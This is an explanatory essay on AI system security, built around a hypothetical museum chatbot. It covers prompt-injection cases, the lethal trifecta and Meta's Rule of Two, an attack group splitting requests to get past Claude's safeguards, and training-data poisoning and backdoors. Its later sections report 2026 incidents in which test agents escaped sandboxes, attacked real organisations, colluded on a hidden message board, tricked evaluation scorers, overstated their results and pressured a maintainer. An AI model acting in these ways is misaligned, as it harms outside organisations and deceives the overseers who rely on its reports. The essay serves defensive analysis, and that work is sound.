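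News reports disagree about whether two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, protected people. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) and The Decoder said at the time that it didn't. Whittaker, who had seen Meta's later notice to the people affected, says the flaw worked only on accounts without two-factor login. His report is probably more reliable.

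A chatbot with few powers of its own can also put its operator at risk if it can ask other agents for help. The podcast's host, Lenny Rachitsky, read out a researcher's description of such a problem in ServiceNow's software for running company services. The researcher had instructed a seemingly harmless agent to recruit more powerful ones. Together, the agents could read, change and delete database records and email their contents, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on. The passage describes a researcher's demonstration in which no customer lost anything, although Schulhoff wondered whether it was the first case of real damage. Even so, an operator has to count the powers an agent can borrow from other agents as well as its own.

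### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's *lethal trifecta* is a test for whether an attacker can use prompt injection to steal data. A system fails the test if it combines:

- "Access to your private data".
- "Exposure to untrusted content", which means any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model.
- The ability to communicate externally "in a way that could be used to steal your data".

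The attacker needs the chatbot to have untrusted content, private data and a way to send that data out. He puts a command in the untrusted content, the model reads the private data, and the system sends it to him. The museum's chatbot gained private data when the museum added internal files, and a way to send it out when the museum added pictures. It already had some untrusted content in the dealer's letter, and web search added a great deal more. No single addition was alarming, and a different member of staff might have approved each one.

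By June 2025, Willison had found this combination in more than a dozen well-known products, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Slack. The makers quickly fixed nearly all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But he warns that makers can't protect people who connect tools from different sources themselves. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the rapid spread of OpenClaw, a free AI agent that runs on its owner's computer and acts without waiting for a request. It is most useful when its owner gives it access to everything, which is also when it is most likely to meet all three conditions.

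The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An attacker who makes the museum's chatbot refund 1,000 tickets steals no data, and Meta's Instagram attackers mainly wanted the accounts. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, extends the idea to such cases. Until research finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, agents "must satisfy no more than two of the following three properties within a session":

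- **A:** "An agent can process untrustworthy inputs". Examples are emails from strangers and pages from the open web.
- **B:** "An agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data". This includes company secrets and the settings of live software as well as personal details.
- **C:** "An agent can change state or communicate externally". Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a database record.

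A session ends when the agent starts again with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent shouldn't run on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the operator needs another reliable check.

Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the inbox to an attacker. The developer can stop this with any one of three restrictions. The assistant can read only messages from trusted senders, it can work with a test inbox that contains no private data, or it can be limited to writing to trusted recipients or showing each draft to the user. An agent's access can also change partway through a task. For instance, it could search the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening any internal files.

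The rule is easy to apply to a chatbot that reads the museum's loan agreements, but harder to apply to one that handles ticket orders. A visitor asking about his own order is reading his own data, so there is little for him to steal. To the museum, he is still an untrusted source, because he can try to persuade the chatbot to give him a refund he isn't owed. The museum therefore has to judge each property in the rule from its own point of view as well as the customer's.

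### The power to change things without private data

The combination closest to a plain chatbot is an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things, but has no private data to leak. Meta labelled this combination "safe" in its original diagram of the Rule of Two. Willison liked the rule a lot, but objected that such an agent can still do harm. He saw no neat way to fix this, because an exception for that pair would complicate a rule whose main attraction is its simplicity.

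Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, even one without private data. An agent without B can freely write to and communicate with systems, but only those that don't matter to its user's security, such as a sealed test environment. Meta also changed the label on the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk".

Suppose the museum lets its chatbot book places on free guided tours and asks visitors only for the number of people. The chatbot handles no private data, but an attacker could book every place for the next year, leaving none for schools. On Ayzenberg's reading, the booking system is sensitive because the museum depends on it. The chatbot therefore has all three properties, not only A and C, and needs human review or another reliable check.

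His reading gives the better answer, but it makes the rule harder to use. Besides asking whether the chatbot has any private data, the museum now has to decide in advance which systems matter, and people tend to overlook the dull ones. In this case the check can be simple, such as limiting each booking to six places and confirming it by email, though that means collecting email addresses.

Willison's objection also covers harm to people outside the organisation. An agent that can post messages on public websites may have no access to anything its operator values, but someone could still use it to harass a stranger.

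The plain chatbot easily satisfies the Rule of Two, but that doesn't make its answers safe. Meta says the rule isn't enough to protect against models helping attackers, invented facts, an agent's own mistakes, or injections that only put false information into an answer. An operator could comply with the rule and still have the problems Air Canada had.

### When the user is the attacker

In most of these incidents, the attacker wanted something from someone else's system, but tools also help people who misuse their own agents. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had tried to break into about 30 organisations using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run commands on a computer. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the group was working for the Chinese state. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model had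 done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

Schulhoff said on Lenny's Podcast that the group got past Claude's safeguards largely by splitting the work into small requests that each looked legitimate. The individual requests didn't show the model what they were for, which is the weakness Narayanan and Kapoor had described. They also thought providers could recognise misuse by monitoring accounts, and Anthropic did eventually detect the group and ban its accounts.

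With a plain chatbot, the group would have had to copy out each command, run it, and paste the result back. Claude Code did this by itself, faster than any team of people could. This was useful even without secret information from the model, so it makes little difference that hacking techniques are public. In the formula for marginal risk, tools can increase the number of attempts, *A*, even if they don't improve the chance that any single attempt succeeds.

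The figures come from Anthropic alone, and outsiders can't check how it measured the model's share of the work. According to the report, Claude often overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its output. A state-backed group could probably have attacked the same organisations without Claude, though perhaps more slowly or with more staff.

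Neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two protects against this, because the attacker chose the tools and wanted the agent to use them. If the museum lets visitors run any code they like, it should at least make sure that the computer running the code can't connect to anyone else's.

### What the remedies cost

The Economist suggested that AI companies copy the engineers of Victorian England, who overbuilt their bridges because they couldn't trust the quality of their iron. Willison, in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, rejects this as a security method. He is right about prompt injection, because an attacker searches for the weakest point in a defence, whereas a bridge only has to carry its load. He would instead remove one part of the trifecta, and thinks the easiest to remove is usually the route by which data can leave the system.

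For the museum, this could mean showing pictures and links only from its own website. Visitors would lose links to other museums, which is a small loss. An assistant that books travel or answers email can't give up outside communication so easily, because those tasks require it.

*Least privilege*, an old principle of computer security, means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. Schulhoff describes an email assistant that decides which permissions it needs before it reads any messages. If the user wants a summary, the assistant gets permission to read but not to send, so a hidden command to forward the inbox has no effect. The protection fails when the user asks the assistant to read new messages and forward the important ones, because that task needs both permissions. Schulhoff had presented this design as CaMeL, a defence from Google, but in a February 2026 correction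 he said that he had mischaracterised CaMeL and that the attack he described doesn't work against it.

Narrow permissions cause little inconvenience when the task is narrow. The museum's software could let the chatbot see an order only after the visitor has typed the order number and the email address, and it could send refunds only to the card that paid. Honest visitors would hardly notice. Account recovery is harder to restrict without shutting out legitimate users. Requiring a confirmation from the old email address would have blocked Meta's attackers, but it would also have blocked people who had lost that address, who are among those who most need account recovery. They would need a slower process, probably ending with a human.

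With *isolation*, an operator accepts that the model may do something harmful and limits the damage it can cause. In May 2026 Anthropic described how it does this for its own products. Claude Cowork, which works on a user's files, runs inside a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer separate from the real one. Anthropic also restricts which outside addresses its agents can contact. It keeps passwords out of the isolated area so that an agent can't leak them, whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or the model itself.

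Isolation still depends on someone noticing every opening. Anthropic admitted that it had missed a way to get data out through its own file service. Isolation also limits what an agent can do. OpenAI's browser has a "logged out mode", in which the agent can use websites but not the user's accounts. Willison thinks this is very smart, but it means the agent can't pay a bill or answer an email. For tasks that need an account, Stuckey recommended giving the agent well-defined jobs on very trusted sites. Willison objected that this leaves security decisions to users, which he considers unfair to almost all of them.

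Human approval leaves the agent more useful, because it can have all three properties while a person checks only the risky steps. This works if the person pays attention. Meta admits that users may confirm a warning without thinking, and that approval doesn't suit an agent working in the background. OpenAI's browser was supposed to pause on sensitive sites unless the user was watching. When Willison tried it on GitHub and an online bank, it carried on after he switched to another application.

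People also get tired of approving actions. In 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", which doesn't ask users to approve each step, the default in Claude Code for several of its paid plans. Willison says the company is very confident in it. The change makes the product much more pleasant to use, and it may be safer than asking people who have stopped reading the questions. But if a model decides which actions are acceptable, the safeguard is again a model reading text that an attacker may have written. Meta hopes research will make such oversight good enough for the Rule of Two, but for now it prefers people and conventional software.

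An operator can make approval more reliable by asking for it rarely and showing exactly what will happen. The museum's chatbot could prepare a refund and leave the decision to a member of staff, who would see the order, the amount and the card without having to read the conversation. Staff could manage a few refunds a day, but a visitor who asked on a Monday, when the museum is closed, would have to wait until Tuesday.

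## When the fault lies in the model itself

Latio's argument assumes that the danger comes from an outsider who wants to get something out of the chatbot. It doesn't account for a model that somebody tampered with before the museum used it, or one that attacks a stranger's computer without being asked.

### Poisoned training data

Providers train models largely on text from the open web, so anyone who publishes a page may be contributing to a future model. *Poisoning* means planting text in the training data to make the model behave as an attacker wants. Attackers often want to create a *backdoor*, where the model behaves normally until a particular phrase, the *trigger*, appears in its context.

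A model learns a backdoor much as it memorises a passage. Each planted document contains the trigger followed by the kind of output the attacker wants, and training makes that output more likely after the trigger. If the trigger is a string of characters that nobody else uses, the rest of the training data does little to counteract this, and the model's other answers hardly change.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so they would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Most of them worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion *parameters*,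 the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The attack worked on every size of model with 250 documents but didn't work with 100. It worked about as well on the largest models as on the smallest, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training tokens. Controlling 0.1 per cent would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. An attacker could plausibly write 250 web pages in a week, but would still have to get them into the provider's dataset and past its cleaning.

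The number makes the result sound more alarming than it is. Gibberish is a nuisance, and Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. Many commercial models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers measured the gibberish before the training that turns a model into an assistant, so the main experiment can't show whether the backdoor would survive that training. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

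Souly and colleagues created a more dangerous backdoor by a different route, giving extra training to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, so that it would refuse harmful requests unless they ended with the trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But an attacker using this method has to get examples into the data that a provider uses for safety training, perhaps by infiltrating a contractor, and the researchers say few people have studied how practical that is. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a commercial assistant explain how to build a weapon.

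Even so, it shows a gap in the reassurance that a model was trained only on public data. That reassurance is about what the model can reveal, and it doesn't rule out poisoning, because the poisoned pages would be public too.

### What a tampered model could do at the museum

The damage depends on who supplies the trigger. If only the attacker knows it, he has a private jailbreak. He can add it to a request for a napalm recipe and get an answer that other visitors can't. Normal testing would probably miss the backdoor, because testers don't know which phrase to try, but a filter that checks the model's answers could still catch the recipe. As with any jailbreak, the people the attacker might harm with the napalm are more at risk than the museum running the chatbot.

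An attacker who wants to reach other visitors needs a trigger that those visitors will type themselves, such as the name of a popular painter. The chatbot could then direct them to a fake ticket site, or tell a programmer to install a package that the attacker controls. This is probably harder to arrange, because genuine pages about the painter would counteract the attacker's influence on the model's answers, and someone is more likely to notice when many people get the same odd advice.

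The model could not send a visitor's conversation to the attacker in either case. In a system with tools, the trigger could set off an action from within an email or a web page. This would resemble prompt injection, except that the text needn't contain anything that looks like an instruction.

"Malicious model" can also mean a model file that carries harmful code. Some file formats for open-weight models, notably Python's pickle format, can contain code that runs as soon as software loads the file. An attacker can use this to steal passwords before anyone has asked the model a question, and the model may still answer normally. This is an ordinary software flaw, and the remedy is to use a format such as safetensors, which stores the model's numbers without any code to run. Changing the format wouldn't remove a backdoor, because a backdoor is in the numbers. The museum avoids the file problem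 because it never downloads the model, but it has no way to inspect the provider's training data.

### Attacks that nobody requested

In July 2026, companies and a government institute found that agents they were testing had attacked real organisations. No outsider had tampered with the models or secretly given them instructions.

In the largest attack, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the case for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. SC Magazine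 UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that much of the activity on the board was about passing "impossible" hacking challenges by tricking the program that scored them. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. Redwood Research attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the only publicly known model named in its summary of the findings.

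OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

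The third discovery was at AISI, which tests models for the UK government. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

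According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. That count includes both serious attacks and ordinary cheating, and it doesn't show how many runs went as intended.

### Faulty containment or the model's own conduct

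One explanation is that the testers placed too few restrictions on the agents. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the providers' cyber filters. Under those conditions, Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. OpenAI noted that AISI had named the networks the agents could attack but hadn't told them what they could and couldn't do on the internet. Errors in the instructions also made some of AISI's tasks look impossible to solve within the rules. In July, Anthropic took a similar view of its own incidents, calling them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's training. Its models had been told to break into something, and in their written reasoning they mostly treated the real targets as part of the exercise.

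Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, editing the evidence each time. When they made it clearer that the target was real, the model's reasoning mentioned possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of the same evidence out of context, those copies were much more likely to classify it as coming from a real system. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It has also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

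Other evidence also suggests that the model itself can be at fault. Some of AISI's agents went outside the exercise even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw to get out. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", a good name for carrying out a request in a way the person making it would never have wanted. One of the Hugging Face investigators called that attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

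Both explanations can be right about the same incident. Anthropic still thinks that isolating its tests from the internet, as it had intended, would have prevented all four of its cases. Operators can use isolation to stop such an attack, but that doesn't explain why the model attempted one. Internet access alone doesn't make a model write malicious packages, since most of AISI's runs had the same connection without any trouble.

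AISI's figures allow a rough comparison between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. However, the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The tasks also varied, and some had faulty instructions. A better comparison would use the same tests for each model.

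### The same system with a different model

AISI ran such a comparison in September 2026. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) used 100 scenarios in which an agent had to solve a difficult hacking exercise, earlier attempts had failed, and the internet seemed to be available by accident. Another model simulated the reply to every command, so the agent could not actually publish anything. The researchers ran each scenario five times and counted how often the agent tried to get malicious code into a project outside the exercise.

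Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports attack rates of 29.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The conditions for Astra and Sol appear to have matched. OpenAI's cyber filters were off, and GPT-5.5 is the only model for which the researchers mention a smaller set of scenarios. With conditions held constant, replacing Sol with Astra made the attack between four and five times as common.

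The models' willingness to attack doesn't fully explain the difference. Some runs ended because the agent couldn't create an account on the outside site, so a less capable model might have made the same attempt and got stuck earlier. Astra may also have behaved differently because it detected the simulation. The researchers consider this the main limitation of their results and think it may have driven some of the attacks, but they still find the behaviour concerning. For an operator, greater skill and greater willingness both make the attack more likely, but they require different remedies from the provider.

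Anthropic found a similar gap when it simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Newer models did worse in AISI's comparison but better in Anthropic's, so neither result supports a general rule about whether newer models are safer.

A model's ranking can also change with the task. OpenAI reports that in its own tests Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra received 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks in one of OpenAI's simulations, or only about one per 1,600 tasks, while Sol received 73. One of Astra's flags was for using a login credential to read private workplace messages, and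 another was for changing a script to bypass a safeguard. These tasks sound more like office work than hacking exercises. On other tests the choice of model matters much less. The Decoder reports that when AISI looked for ordinary cheating in hacking tests, the rates for five models ranged only from 7.8 to 14.1 per cent.

### The same model in a different system

AISI also tested changing Astra's instructions instead of replacing the model. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing, it took unauthorised actions in 26 of 50 runs. After AISI added a sentence telling Astra that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, Astra did so in 4 of 49 runs. The added sentence reduced the rate by more than switching from Astra to Sol did in the main test, though the two reductions come from different sets of scenarios.

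If the museum used Astra as a plain chatbot, with no tools, the model could describe an attack on an open-source project, but it couldn't create an account there or submit code. The rates in the last column of this table therefore follow from the definition of a plain chatbot, while AISI measured the other rates.

| Model | Unrequested attack with simulated internet tools | Unrequested attack as a plain chatbot |
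|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% (fewer scenarios) | 0% |

The zeros are for attacks that the model carries out itself, not for what a visitor might do with its answers.

### Ranking the components

The table makes it hard to call any single component the least risky. The choice of model has no effect on the attack rate without tools, but moves it from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent with them. A reader could therefore blame the tools for everything by looking only at Astra's row, or blame the model by looking only at the middle column. The danger comes from combining a model that will attempt the attack with a system that lets it, so neither has a fixed share of the risk.

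Latio's advice about where to put the controls still largely holds. Removing a tool prevents any model from misusing it, including one that nobody has tested, whereas choosing a well-behaved model depends on tests that may rank models differently from one task to the next. Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal how severe the problem with Mythos 5 was. But Latio's description of the model as the least risky piece doesn't hold for a system with tools. Keeping out untrusted text, as Meta's Rule of Two allows, would not be enough either, because these agents misbehaved without an attacker.

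The argument for controls outside the model is strongest when the operator can remove a tool completely. An agent that has to run code needs isolation instead, and isolation can become less reliable as models improve. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked three models to take over a simulated company network it had hardened against attack. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

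AISI had told the models to attack, so this test measures their ability to attack rather than their tendency to do so uninstructed. It was also easier than attacking a real company, because the network had no human defenders and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had planned. But all three models faced the same network, and only the oldest failed to get in.

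A system can therefore become riskier even when its operator has changed nothing. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as the models became more capable. The museum could make the same mistake more easily, because its provider may replace the model behind the chatbot with a newer one. While the chatbot only answers questions, the staff would need to check whether its answers have got worse. Once it can issue refunds and run code, they should treat a new model as a change to the museum's security and test the whole system again, even though the web page looks the same.
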